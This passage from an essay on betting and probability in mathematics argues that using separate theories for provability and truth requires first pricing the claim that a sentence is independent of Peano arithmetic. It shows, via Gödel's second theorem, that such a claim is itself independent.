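Those who prefer separate theories can point out that bettors want different things. Someone hoping to win the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the P versus NP problem by proving P ≠ NP cares whether the statement is provable, while someone designing a code that would be insecure if P = NP cares whether it is true. A sentence with a 93.5 percent chance of being provable and a 6.5 percent chance of being refutable has the same truth price as U, but is a better choice for a mathematician looking for something to prove.

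With separate theories, one could also treat subjects differently, paying bets on truth in arithmetic, where most people accept definite truth values, and using Weatherson's rule for CH. Under a single classical theory, even someone who agrees with Feferman must be certain of "CH or not CH".

The trouble is in sorting the sentences. To price U by this method, one first needs the probability that it is independent of PA, but that claim is itself an arithmetical sentence, and PA can never prove it:

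1. If U is independent, then PA does not prove U.
2. PA proves that if PA were inconsistent, it would prove U. So if PA proved "PA does not prove U", it would also prove Con(PA).
3. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent PA does not prove Con(PA). So PA does not prove "PA does not prove U", and cannot prove that U is independent.

If U is independent of PA, the claim that it is independent is true, so PA does not refute that claim either, provided that PA's theorems are true. The claim is therefore also independent of PA. Anyone who wants to use a separate theory for independent sentences must first assign a probability to a claim like this one, which is itself independent.

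One can answer this by doing the sorting in a stronger theory. ZFC proves Con(PA), and mathematicians have used it to prove that many sentences are independent of PA. A bettor could use ZFC to decide which rule applies to U. This is close to what mathematicians already do, and it works well when ZFC settles the status of the sentence. When ZFC doesn't settle it, the bettor needs either a probability for what ZFC leaves open or a still stronger theory, to which the same argument applies.
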